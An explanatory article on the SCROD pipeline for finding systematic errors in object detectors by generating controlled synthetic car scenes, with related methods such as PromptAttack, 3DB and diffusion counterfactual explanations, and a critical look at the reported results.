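# Boreiko, Hein and Metzen on finding systematic errors in object detectors with the SCROD pipeline

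## Systematic errors and why ordinary test sets miss them

SCROD (Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint, Detect) is a method for testing object detectors, the models that locate and name the things in a camera image. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen introduced it in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), a paper for a workshop on autonomous vehicles at the International Conference on Computer Vision. SCROD generates artificial street scenes with one car in them. The tester chooses the car's type, colour, angle, size and position as well as the background, and looks for combinations on which a detector repeatedly fails.

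### What a detector outputs and how an average hides a failure

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car" or "bicycle", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers score these boxes by comparing them with boxes that people drew by hand. They measure position by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common rule accepts a detection if the IoU is at least 0.5 and the class is right. If no box passes for a given car, the detector has missed it. If a box is in the right place but has the class "airplane", the detector has found the car but misclassified it.

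The standard measure of a detector's performance is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and plot precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. Each object counts once, so a kind of scene affects the score only in proportion to its share of the test set. If 20 out of 10,000 test cars are orange minivans in snow, a detector that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of recall.

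*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a case of this in a commercial product. Google's Cloud Vision detector had an average precision of 0.7 to 0.8 for bicycles and stop signs on a public benchmark, but it missed both when snow partly covered them.

All images that share a given combination of attributes form a subgroup; Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses the word "slice" for much the same thing. A systematic error is a subgroup that a person can describe and on which a model fails consistently. The description matters as much as the failure, because an engineer who knows that the model fails on snow-covered stop signs can collect more images of them or keep the system off snowy roads. If the mistakes were scattered, the engineer wouldn't know which images to collect or which conditions to avoid.

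For automated driving, the relevant subgroups are those in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) argue in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* that a model in a safety-critical system has to work reasonably well on every subgroup of that domain, however rare. One reason is that a subgroup that is rare in the training data may become common when the cars drive in another region or season. Another is that models learn shortcuts. A classifier whose training images show cows mostly on grass can fail on a cow at the beach, and a test set drawn from the same source will contain few images that could expose this failure.

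Collecting more photographs only partly solves the problem. Six attributes with ten values each define a million subgroups, more than any fleet of camera cars will photograph.

### Other ways of looking, as of 2023

One remedy is to annotate real images with their attributes, as the driving dataset nuScenes does with weather, and score the detector on each subgroup separately. Boreiko and colleagues call this the most reliable way to test a detector, but they object that annotators cannot cover every relevant combination of attributes and that only a few of the existing datasets concern driving.

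Simulators can test a classifier on scenes that no one happened to photograph. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a framework that renders 3D models of objects and varies their pose, zoom, texture or background. It can find failures that occur only when two conditions combine. For example, their test classifier generally recognised an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom against one sunlit mountain backdrop. They also checked the simulator against reality, which few others had done for this kind of tool. They took renderings of household objects, half of them classified correctly and half wrongly, then rebuilt each scene in a real room and photographed it. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time, though less often for metal objects such as a hammer. This is good evidence that the simulator's results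 carry over to real scenes, but the test covered only one classifier and one carefully modelled room.

Most of the work is in preparing the 3D models. Each object needs a mesh and each scene needs a 3D environment, and for the room experiment Leclerc and colleagues scanned some objects themselves and adjusted the surface textures by hand. Once the meshes exist, testing is fast (one of the researchers went from a hypothesis about coffee mugs to a result in under a day). But a tester who wants many car types in many streets has to obtain all the models first, which is why Boreiko and colleagues consider the approach too labour-intensive to scale.

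AdaVision, the tool from Gao and colleagues, uses only real images and lets a person direct the search. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to fetch matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. The user marks a few results as passes or failures, and the tool then fetches pictures that resemble the failures. In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures with this feedback loop as with text search alone. A strong image classifier failed on about 28% of new pictures that matched AdaVision's descriptions, compared with 7 to 9% for descriptions from Domino, the Stanford lab's automatic method, which clusters the errors in an existing validation set.

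Boreiko and colleagues see two limits here. A person has to take part in the search, and the search can only return existing images, so the user cannot ask for the same car turned by ten degrees. Gao and colleagues add that CLIP's retrieval gets worse as the description gets more complex. Rare combinations of attributes need such descriptions.

### PromptAttack

The remaining option is to generate the images with a text-to-image model. SCROD's direct predecessor in this is PromptAttack, by Metzen, Robin Hutmacher, N. Grace Hua, Boreiko and Dan Zhang. It tests image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture and draw no boxes.

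Metzen and colleagues begin by defining what they are looking for. For a subgroup z and a classifier f, the excess risk is

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z).

R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on images from the subgroup, where a higher loss means a worse answer. R_B(z) is the loss that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true probability of every class given the image. It is high, for example, in fog so thick that a shape could equally be a van or a truck, because no classifier could reliably tell them apart. Subtracting R_B(z) from R_f(z) gives R(z), the avoidable loss. The subgroups with the highest R(z), if it is high enough, are the systematic errors.

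The method approximates these quantities because they can't be computed exactly. It replaces real photographs with images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. The prompt names the true class, so the correct label is known. The method also considers only subgroups in which the class should be unambiguous, so that R_B(z) is close to zero and R(z) is roughly R_f(z). The loss is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. To search for confusion with one particular class, such as snowplows, the method instead ranks subgroups by the probability that the classifier gives to that class.

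The text comes from a template with blanks for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. A completed template might read "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The word "minivan" gets 1.5 times the normal weight, which makes the picture more likely to contain one.

Filling in every combination would take too long, and the authors cut the number down by combinatorial testing. Take three attributes with two values each: orange or black, snow or sun, forest or city. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 subgroups. If it is enough that every pair of values occurs somewhere, four will do:

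- orange, snow, forest
- orange, sun, city
- black, snow, city
- black, sun, forest

Metzen and colleagues chose subgroups so that every combination of values for any three attributes was tested at least once. Their vehicle experiment had 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds (some of these lists include "unspecified"), which makes 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups. Covering every combination of background, colour and weather takes at least 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170 subgroups, and they report a plan with 1,230. At 16 images per subgroup, that is 19,680 images instead of 299,520. However, the plan can miss a failure that occurs only when four or five particular values appear together.

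Some of the generated images will have no minivan, or one of the wrong colour, so the method takes the median loss over the 16 images instead of the mean. Suppose 13 good images each give a loss of 0.02 and three bad ones each give a loss of 1. The mean is about 0.20, which looks like a problem with the classifier, while the median stays at 0.02. However, a real failure on a quarter of the images can also leave the median unchanged if the classifier is confidently correct on the rest.

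Metzen told ICCV Daily (2023), the conference's newspaper, that other work often just showcases examples, which gives no idea of how much a method overlooks. To measure this, he and his colleagues planted errors of their own. They built a car-or-truck classifier from CLIP and added extra text queries so that cars of one chosen colour, type and background tended to be classified as trucks. They did this for 20 of 100 possible subgroups, one at a time, and checked where PromptAttack ranked the planted one. With 16 or more images per subgroup, the ranking was very close to optimal. Images made in only five denoising steps were visibly poor but still worked well. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion did much worse than v1.5, which the researchers attributed to images that followed the prompt less faithfully. The benchmark is a fair test of the ranking, but its three attributes are easy to express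 in words and do not include angle or position.

On real classifiers, the best-known find is the orange minivan. The older network VGG16 labelled 25% of the pictures from the prompt quoted above as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B labelled 99% of them correctly. The authors take this contrast as indirect evidence that the pictures do show minivans. When they changed only one of size, colour, weather or background, a third classifier, ViT-B/16, still labelled at least 97% of the pictures correctly, but when they changed all four together, it labelled 300 out of 1,000 as snowplows. As an explanation, they suggest that snowplows are often orange and often stand in front of snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plough.

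The authors then picked 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows, so the error is not an artefact of the image generator. But ConvNeXt-B also mislabelled six. Sixteen hand-filtered photographs cannot establish an error rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1% and six out of 16. This suggests that synthetic images can reveal that a weakness exists and still miss it in a particular model.

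### What a text prompt cannot set

PromptAttack depends on the generated images matching their prompts, and often they did not. According to the captions to the sample images in Metzen and colleagues, the "rear views" of the orange minivan were a mixture of rear and side views, a prompt for minivans in front of people often produced no people, and "lightning" usually came out as good lighting. If an image contains no minivan at all, the classifier may be right to reject it, and the method will report a false error. ICCV Daily pointed out that nobody can screen thousands of images by hand to rule this out. The method can also attribute a real failure to the wrong description, so an engineer who then collects rear views of orange minivans may be collecting the wrong images.

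Boreiko, Hein and Metzen call the deeper problem a language bottleneck, meaning that some sets of images, such as those that share a geometric layout, are hard to describe in words. This is a bigger problem for detectors than for classifiers because detectors have to place boxes, so the bottleneck rules out much of what a tester would want to vary.

Boreiko and colleagues show that a text-to-image model can fail to follow a precise prompt. They asked Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a blue sports car, rotated by 50 degrees, in the centre of the image on a grey background. They generated it with four seeds, the numbers that fix the generator's randomness, so that each picture was different. The car's orientation was neither correct nor consistent across the pictures, and the car did not fit in the frame. In one picture the colours of the car and the background were mixed up. This is a known weakness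 called the attribute-binding problem, in which the model does not reliably match each adjective to its noun. The model probably handles angles poorly because the captions in its training data seldom give a rotation in degrees or a position in the frame.

Rewording the prompt will not let a tester rotate the car from 50 to 60 degrees without changing anything else. SCROD therefore controls geometry outside the prompt. A separate model receives the rotation angle as a number, and ordinary image scaling and shifting set the car's size and position.

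## How SCROD builds a test image

SCROD divides the work among several models so that each controls only a few attributes. Boreiko and colleagues' example starts with a side-view photograph of a black sports car and ends with a green sports car at a different angle on a snowy street. They timed each stage on an A100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU), one image at a time.

### Cutting out and recolouring the car

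The photograph determines the car's type. Segment Anything, a model from Meta, removes everything around the car in about 4 seconds. It takes an image and a hint, such as a point or a rough box, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained it on 1.1 billion masks from 11 million photographs. When professional annotators corrected about 50,000 of its automatic masks, 94% of the originals had an IoU above 0.9 with the corrected version. The model can still miss fine structures, add small stray pieces and draw boundaries that are less crisp than they could be. On a car, it might miss an aerial or part of a wing mirror.

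A Canny edge detector, a classical algorithm that marks places where brightness changes sharply, then turns the cut-out car into a line drawing. The drawing keeps the outline, windows and wheels but has no colour. ControlNet generates a new car from this drawing in about 20 seconds, and a text prompt, "new green sports car", sets its colour. Boreiko and colleagues note that the same step could make the car dirty or clean.

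ControlNet is an addition to Stable Diffusion. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, froze the original network and made a trainable copy of the part that encodes the image. The copy also receives the line drawing. For a block F with weights Θ, an input x and an encoded drawing c, the output becomes

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c)).

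Θ_c denotes the copy's weights, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero when training begins, and the model behaves exactly like Stable Diffusion. Training then gradually increases the drawing's influence on the image without damaging what the frozen network already does well.

The colour still depends on text, so the attribute-binding problem can return at this stage. It should be milder than in PromptAttack, because the prompt names only one object and one colour. Any green that spills into the background is removed in the next step, when Segment Anything cuts out the new car. But no later step corrects a car generated in the wrong colour.

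### Rotating it without a 3D model

The second cut-out goes to Zero-1-to-3, which takes one picture of an object and generates a view of it from another angle in about 2 seconds. Stable Diffusion has been trained on pictures of most objects from most sides, but it has no control for choosing a side. In *Zero-1-to-3*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) prompted it for a chair, and most of the chairs faced forward. To add this control, they took more than 800,000 3D models from a public collection, rendered 12 views of each, and trained Stable Diffusion further on pairs of views. Given one view and the change in camera position, it had to produce the other. A tester who uses the finished system needs only a flat picture of the object, not a 3D model.

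The model takes the change in camera position as four numbers: the vertical angle, the sine and cosine of the horizontal angle, and the distance. Using the sine and cosine avoids the jump between 359 and 0 degrees. In SCROD's example, the car turns only about its vertical axis, although the model could also tilt it.

The main weakness is that the model has to generate whatever the input picture does not show. A side view shows almost nothing of a car's front, so at a rotation of 90 degrees the grille, headlights and windscreen come from what the model learned about other objects, and a new seed can produce a different front. Liu and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, since a single picture does not determine what the hidden sides look like. But a tester who changes the seed can also change the car itself, probably more at large angles than at small ones.

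Liu and colleagues trained their model on single objects against plain backgrounds, so they remove the background from ordinary photographs before using it. SCROD needs its second cut-out for the same reason.

A later critique, *Fixing the Perspective* (2024), argues that Zero-1-to-3 makes poor use of the information it receives. The model takes in the angle and a summary of the input picture through cross-attention, which normally weighs several pieces of information against each other. Here the two are combined into a single vector, so there is nothing to weigh and cross-attention reduces to a linear transformation. This does not establish that the generated cars are at the wrong angle. However, Boreiko and colleagues do not report measuring how closely the generated angle matches the requested one, and an error of a few degrees would matter because their method compares cars at angles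 10 degrees apart.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on 256 × 256 pixel images because larger ones made training slower and less stable. SCROD therefore passes the image of the rotated car through a Stable Diffusion upscaler, which quadruples its width and height in 19 seconds. The upscaler generates the added detail and cannot recover it from the original photograph, so it sharpens a malformed headlight without correcting its shape.

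### Size, position and background

SCROD then shrinks the car and moves it within the frame using ordinary image operations, without any model. The placement is precise to the pixel, but the geometry is only approximate, because in a real street the camera would view a car at the side of the frame from a different angle, and SCROD does not adjust the rotation for this. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024), which introduces BEV2EGO, describes SCROD as able to generate only one centred object. The 2023 paper lists location among the attributes SCROD controls, but its table of notable failures has no column for position.

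The tester can make the background a plain colour or have an outpainting model generate a street around the car. A plain colour needs no model and removes most of the cues that a detector might take from the surroundings. The outpainting model takes about 5 seconds and works from a prompt such as "sports car is driving on snowy street". It can add shadows and reflections that match the scene, which a tester would not get by pasting the car into an existing photograph.

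### Over-generation and the custom outpainting model

When Boreiko and colleagues built SCROD, they found no strong model for outpainting around a cut-out object. The obvious substitute was an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture. To paint a street around a car, the hole would be everything except the car. But the model often continued the car past its outline and turned it into a bigger vehicle, a fault the researchers call over-generation. This is probably because the holes in an inpainting model's training pictures often cut through objects, so continuing whatever touches the edge is usually correct.

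Over-generation spoils a test because the car no longer has the size or shape the tester chose, and the tester's original box no longer fits it. If the car grows by half in both width and height, a detector's perfect box around the enlarged car has an IoU of at most 1/(1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.44 with the original box. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the tester would record a miss even though the detector was right.

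As a remedy, Boreiko and colleagues further trained the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19,721 photographs from COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes, and BDD100k, a driving dataset. Only about 8,000 BDD100k images have the object outlines that this training requires, so more than half of the photographs must come from COCO. The model had to reproduce each full photograph from a copy with everything but the road users and traffic lights blanked out, and a caption written by another model, BLIP-2. Since the real photograph shows road or sky where a car ends, this training rewards the model for keeping the car's outline unchanged.

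To get more varied inputs, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen also dropped some objects at random, with probability 0.5, if other objects covered at least 10% of the image. The target photograph still contained the dropped objects, so the model also learned to add vehicles and people to a scene.

They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for this training, a technique that Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in *LoRA* (2021). Adjusting all of a large model's weights on a small dataset can destroy abilities it already has. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

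y = Wx + BAx.

The rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A, here 32. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W, the correction has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model (*BaLoRA*, 2026). Boreiko and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps of eight images each, or about six passes through the data.

The 2023 paper supports the remedy by comparing the two models on a sedan in a snowy street, with the same seed and prompt. The standard model enlarges the sedan, while the new one preserves its boundary. One comparison cannot show how often the remedy works, and the authors did not publish measurements until 2024, when the results were mixed. The model also has no information about where the road should be, so the image can show a car driving on trees or on the sea.

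### What the seeds vary

In the last stage, the detector runs on the finished image, and the tester checks whether it reports a car. SCROD repeats this with 16 seeds for each combination of attributes. With a plain background, the seeds vary the rotation step, which produces 16 versions of the car with the hidden sides filled in differently. With an outpainted background, SCROD uses one generated car and varies only the surroundings.

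The 16 outpainted images share one car, so if a detector fails on all of them, a defect in that car could explain every failure, and someone has to look at the car to rule this out. A single malformed car is unlikely to be the cause when a detector fails on all 16 plain images.

### The cost of an exhaustive search

SCROD searches by brute force. A realistic grid, based on the settings of the 2024 paper, has 19 angles (from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 10), 7 sizes, 5 car types, 11 colours and 6 backgrounds. This gives 19 × 7 × 5 × 11 × 6 = 43,890 combinations, or 702,240 images with 16 seeds each. The reported times add up to 50 seconds per image, so running the whole pipeline afresh for each image would take more than 400 days on one GPU.

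Most of this work is unnecessary because the stages build on one another. One cut-out serves every colour of a car type, and one recoloured car serves every angle. An upscaled view serves every size and background. With one seed for the car and 16 for the surroundings, and with 4 seconds assumed for the second cut-out as well, the work comes to:

| Stage | Runs | Seconds per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
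| First cut-out | 5 | 4 | 20 seconds |
| Recolouring | 55 | 20 | 18 minutes |
| Second cut-out | 55 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Rotation | 1,045 | 2 | 35 minutes |
| Upscaling | 1,045 | 19 | 5.5 hours |
| Outpainting | 702,240 | 5 | 41 days |

Outpainting accounts for more than 99% of the total compute time. A plain background avoids outpainting, but the rotation and upscaling steps then have to run for all 16 seeds. Producing these 16,720 views at 21 seconds each takes about four GPU-days. After that, adding more sizes and background colours takes almost no extra compute.

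The 41-day estimate is also based on outpainting a new street for every size of car. The captions to the paper's realistic examples describe a faster procedure, which shrinks the image before giving it to the detector. The same street can then be used for all seven sizes, so outpainting takes about six days. But this is a slightly different test, because the detector gets a low-resolution picture of the whole scene instead of a sharp picture with a small car in it.

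A company with 41 GPUs could finish even the longer search in a day, and larger batches would probably speed it up further. But every new attribute multiplies the compute required. Testing ten positions in the frame would raise it from 41 GPU-days to more than 400.

Boreiko and colleagues leave a more efficient search to future work. Two candidates are combinatorial testing, which PromptAttack used, and random sampling, which the BEV2EGO study used to select 1,200 scenes. Either approach can miss a failure that occurs at one angle but disappears 10 degrees away.

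### Limits of the design and replaceable parts

SCROD checks whether a detector finds a single car, so it cannot test one car partly hidden behind another, which is common in traffic. The experiments cover only cars, although Boreiko, Hein and Metzen expect the method to work for other objects that are well represented in the generators' training data. They also acknowledge that their control over the scene is limited by the quality of the existing models they use. Because each model works on the previous one's output, an early error can reach the final image.

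All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and Boreiko, Hein and Metzen designed the pipeline so that testers could replace them. In 2024 they themselves replaced Zero-1-to-3 with its successor, Zero123-XL. According to *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024), the successor to Segment Anything extends the model to video but still has trouble with cluttered scenes, which hardly matters for a photograph of one car. Newer models are not always better for testing, as PromptAttack's results with later versions of Stable Diffusion showed, so a tester who replaces a model has to check again that the images match the requested attributes.

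## What SCROD found and how it relates to counterfactual explanations

Boreiko and colleagues ran SCROD on five detectors. Three of them (FCOS, RetinaNet2 and FasterRCNN2) have the highest mAP on the COCO benchmark among the detectors in the widely used torchvision software library. The other two (YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x6) are a very small and a very large model from the YOLOv5 family. Missed and misclassified cars both count as errors. The angles below are relative to the original side view, so −90 degrees shows the car end-on.

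### Cars on plain backgrounds

The main experiment used plain backgrounds in 11 colours and 16 seeds per combination of attributes. Averaged over all subgroups, YOLOv5n failed on 59% of the images, FCOS on 30%, FasterRCNN2 on 27%, RetinaNet2 on 17% and YOLOv5x6 on 7%. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen conclude that detectors deal well with the synthetic images. That is fair for YOLOv5x6 but harder to defend for YOLOv5n, which failed on most of them. The YOLOv5x6 result also means that about 93% of the images contain a car that a good detector can recognise. The averages don't estimate error rates on the road, because they give every combination the same weight and real streets don't have plain coloured backgrounds.

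Boreiko, Hein and Metzen also list some of the worst subgroups. Four are below, with the most frequent wrong class for the detectors that failed most. "Any" means the figure is an average over all values of that attribute, and "mouse" is the computer accessory.

| Car, angle and background | Size reduction | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet2 | FasterRCNN2 | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car, −90°, blue | any | 98% (airplane) | 90% (mouse) | 96% (mouse) | 94% (kite) | 83% (giraffe) |
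| Sports car of any colour, −50°, grey | 6× | 70% (airplane) | 50% (kite) | 4% | 100% (airplane) | 0% |
| Yellow sports car, 0°, grey | 2× | 94% (motorcycle) | 31% | 100% (motorcycle) | 0% | 50% (motorcycle) |
| Sedan of any colour, 0°, blue | 6× | 100% (airplane) | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest case is the second row, where FasterRCNN2 failed on every image of the small sports car on grey, whatever the car's colour, and usually or always mistook it for an airplane. YOLOv5x6 made no errors on the same images. Boreiko and colleagues then took one of the failures, kept the seed, reduced the car by a factor of 4 instead of 6 and made the background black, which removed the error. They changed size and background together, so the example does not show which of the two mattered.

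The background is a plausible cause of the error. Photographs of airplanes and kites often show a small object against an even sky, and a small car on plain grey or blue looks similar in that respect. If so, the error is real but has little to do with streets.

### Cars in generated streets

The second experiment placed the cars in outpainted scenes. FCOS labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images at −80 degrees, but labelled it correctly in all 16 at −70 degrees. It also mistook a purple SUV on a foggy beach for a bus in all 16 images. When the images were shrunk by a factor of 2 instead of 4.5, so that the SUV appeared larger, FCOS labelled it correctly in 13.

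RetinaNet2 labelled an orange smart car on a rainy lawn as a truck or a bus in all 16 images, and recolouring the car black corrected this. The same change worked for a pink coupe in a city, which RetinaNet2 had got wrong in 15 of 16 images. FasterRCNN2 made no errors on any of these four scenes.

An older version of FasterRCNN did fail in another scene, a brown sports car in a forest. It recognised the car in only one of 16 images. In the others it missed the car or reported a boat, a bench, a bed or a train.

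The pairs differ in how much they hold constant. The SUV pair holds the most constant, since the tester can shrink the same finished picture by two different factors. For the coupe, Zero-1-to-3 generates a new view at −70 degrees, and the outpainting model then paints a new street around a slightly different outline. Recolouring happens earlier in the pipeline, so the black smart car is a newly generated car based on the same line drawing. Although the tester changed only the viewing angle or the colour in these last two cases, the images also differ in other ways.

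### What 16 failures out of 16 establish

If a detector's true failure rate on a subgroup is p, the chance that it fails on all of 16 independent images is p¹⁶. This equals 5% when p = 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.83, so 16 failures in 16 images are compatible, at the 5% level, with a true failure rate as low as about 83%. By the same calculation, no failures in 16 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The gap between FCOS and FasterRCNN2 on the purple coupe is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of seeds.

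That calculation assumes that the tester chose the subgroup in advance, but SCROD searches a large grid of subgroups and reports the worst cases. With a realistic grid of 43,890 subgroups, a strict correction for the number of tests divides the 5% by 43,890, and the lower limit drops from 83% to about 43%.

Whether chance could explain a subgroup with 16 failures out of 16 depends on the detector. If YOLOv5n failed at random on 59% of all images, it would still fail on all 16 images in about nine of the 43,890 subgroups. If FCOS failed at random on 30%, this would happen in about one subgroup in 230 million, so its failures must cluster in some way. The rows that average over an attribute are stronger evidence than a single run of 16 because they rest on more images. For example, YOLOv5n failed on all 176 images of a pink smart car at −90 degrees across all 11 backgrounds.

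A simple remedy is to test the worst subgroups again with new seeds, which Boreiko and colleagues do not report doing. If only one subgroup were retested, a second run of 16 failures would support the 83% limit without any correction for the original search. Raising the limit to 95% would take 59 failures in a row.

The other difficulty is that the 16 street images are not independent, because they share one car image. They show that FCOS fails on this picture of a purple coupe in most foggy streets, but they are closer to one sample than to 16 as evidence about purple coupes at −80 degrees.

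However, outpainting does not keep the car perfectly fixed. In the BEV2EGO study, Boreiko and colleagues compared the pixels inside the cars before and after outpainting in 120 scenes with two cars each. A LoRA model trained the same way as SCROD's preserved those pixels worst of the four models tested. New seeds may therefore also alter the car slightly, in ways the tester does not control.

### Whether the generator could be at fault

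Boreiko and colleagues argue that the errors occur mostly in a single detector, which indicates that the generation process did not cause them. This rules out one kind of fault, since YOLOv5x6 would hardly have recognised the grey-background sports car every time if the generator had produced a shapeless lump.

But one detector may be much more sensitive to an artefact than the others. Diffusion models and upscalers can leave faint textures that real photographs lack, and FasterRCNN2 might react to such a texture on an otherwise well-formed car. It would then do better on a photograph of the same car, and the reported weakness would exist only on synthetic images.

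The listed subgroups are also weak evidence that errors are mostly specific to one detector, because Boreiko, Hein and Metzen chose them for that property. Even so, detectors shared some of the errors. YOLOv5n and FCOS both failed on every image of the pink smart car, and FCOS failed on all 16 images of both street scenes that the paper presents as errors of RetinaNet2.

The black sports car on blue is the most serious exception, since all five detectors failed on at least 83% of its images. By the authors' own reasoning, this suggests that the generator is at fault. The camera angle also fits that explanation, because Zero-1-to-3 has to invent nearly all of an end-on view. The authors state that the images for this subgroup show cars, but the example they print shows the sports car on grey instead of blue. A car seen end-on without a road may also just be hard to recognise. A tester could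 distinguish between the two explanations by cutting real black sports cars out of photographs taken from that angle and placing them on the same blue background.

### Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

A 10-degree turn that changes the detector's label from "suitcase" to "car" resembles a visual counterfactual explanation, a small, realistic change to an image that alters a model's decision. The SCROD paper does not use the word "counterfactual", but Boreiko and Hein had worked on such explanations for image classifiers before they built the pipeline.

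Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from a photograph x₀ and a target class k, and look for the image x that solves

maximise log p(k | x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε.

Here p(k | x) is the classifier's confidence in class k, d is a distance between images and ε is the largest change allowed. The search follows the classifier's gradient, which is the direction of pixel changes that raises the confidence fastest.

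Attackers solve the same problem to make adversarial examples, which are images with nearly invisible noise that fools a network. On an ordinary classifier, the search finds this noise, which doesn't explain the classifier's decision. The researchers therefore used a robust classifier, which was trained on such attacks. Noise alone no longer fools it, so the search has to add visible features of the target class.

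The choice of distance determines what the change looks like. Under the usual Euclidean distance (l₂), changing one pixel value by 1 is as large a change as changing 100 values by 0.1 each, so the search tends to alter the whole picture, background included. Under the l₁ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, the spread-out change is ten times as large as the single-value change, and the search produces isolated pixels in garish colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose l₁.₅, under which the spread-out change is about 2.2 times as large. In a study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged 38% of the l₁.₅ images realistic, compared with 34% for l₂ and 24% for l₁.

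When the method's target class was "granny smith", something like text kept appearing in the changed images. The researchers looked at the 1,300 training photographs of these apples and found watermarks on 90, of which 53 came from one stock-photo agency. When they added that agency's watermark to test images, an ordinary ResNet50's precision on the class (the share of its "granny smith" predictions that were correct) fell from 90% to 53%. The counterfactual images had suggested that the classifier used watermarks as a shortcut, and the researchers confirmed this by changing one named feature, the watermark, and counting errors.

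### Diffusion counterfactuals

Robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones, so a method restricted to them cannot explain the models that people use. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, removed the restriction with a diffusion model. They add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, so that the rough layout survives, and then let the model remove the noise again. At each step they push the image in the direction

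g = 0.1 · u − 0.15 · v.

The vector u points towards higher confidence in the target class. The vector v points away from the original photograph, so subtracting it acts as a distance penalty. Because both vectors have length 1, the same two weights work for different images and classifiers.

For an ordinary classifier, the gradient is too noisy to produce visible features. The cone projection therefore takes the gradient of a second, robust classifier and rotates it, if necessary, until it lies within 30 degrees of the tested classifier's gradient. A small step in that direction still raises the tested classifier's confidence because the angle is below 90 degrees. With a limit of 15 degrees or less, the images often showed no features of the target class. With a wider cone, however, the image partly reflects what the robust model has learned, so the tested model may not rely on a feature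 that appears in it.

Twenty participants rated 44 sets of images. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62% of the diffusion counterfactuals, compared with 48% for the sparse method and 39% for Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method. They rated Blended Diffusion's images realistic more often (52%, against 35% for the diffusion counterfactuals), but partly because it sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. In a comparison of several classifiers, the text on the apples did not appear for two newer networks trained on more data, which is consistent with the idea that models can differ in the shortcuts they use.

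### Real photographs as confirmation

A counterfactual image shows that a classifier responds to a feature in a generated picture. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for the same kind of reliance on spurious features in real images. They call a feature harmful if it triggers a class when the object is absent, as when a bird feeder causes a classifier to predict "hummingbird" for an image with no hummingbird in it.

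They split a robust classifier's evidence for each class into components and had a person inspect ten components per class. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and after a second check it yielded 322 harmful features in 233 classes. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, is strong evidence that these features mislead classifiers in real photographs as well as generated images. It doesn't measure how common the errors are, because a photograph was included only if at least two of four classifiers had already made the error on it.

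*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) combines a generator with this kind of check. It adjusts the starting noise and text inputs of Stable Diffusion until one classifier assigns high confidence to a class and another does not. A comparison of a CLIP classifier with a conventional one showed that CLIP labelled generated images of stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and of a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same errors on similar real photographs, and mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

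DiG-IN also produces counterfactuals, without needing a robust classifier. Participants preferred them to the earlier diffusion counterfactuals in 60% of comparisons and preferred the earlier ones in 18%.

### How SCROD's pairs compare

| Method | What changes | Access to the tested model | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse counterfactuals | Pixels of a photograph | Gradients, and the model must be robust | A visible change that raises confidence in a class |
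| Diffusion counterfactuals | Content of a photograph | Gradients, usually with a second, robust model | The same for ordinary classifiers |
| Spurious ImageNet | Nothing; the photographs are real | Outputs only, once the dataset exists | A feature triggers a class without the object |
| DiG-IN (disagreement search) | The generator's noise and text inputs | Gradients of both classifiers | Realistic images on which two classifiers disagree |
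| SCROD | A named attribute of a synthetic scene | Outputs only | A change in error rate over many seeds |

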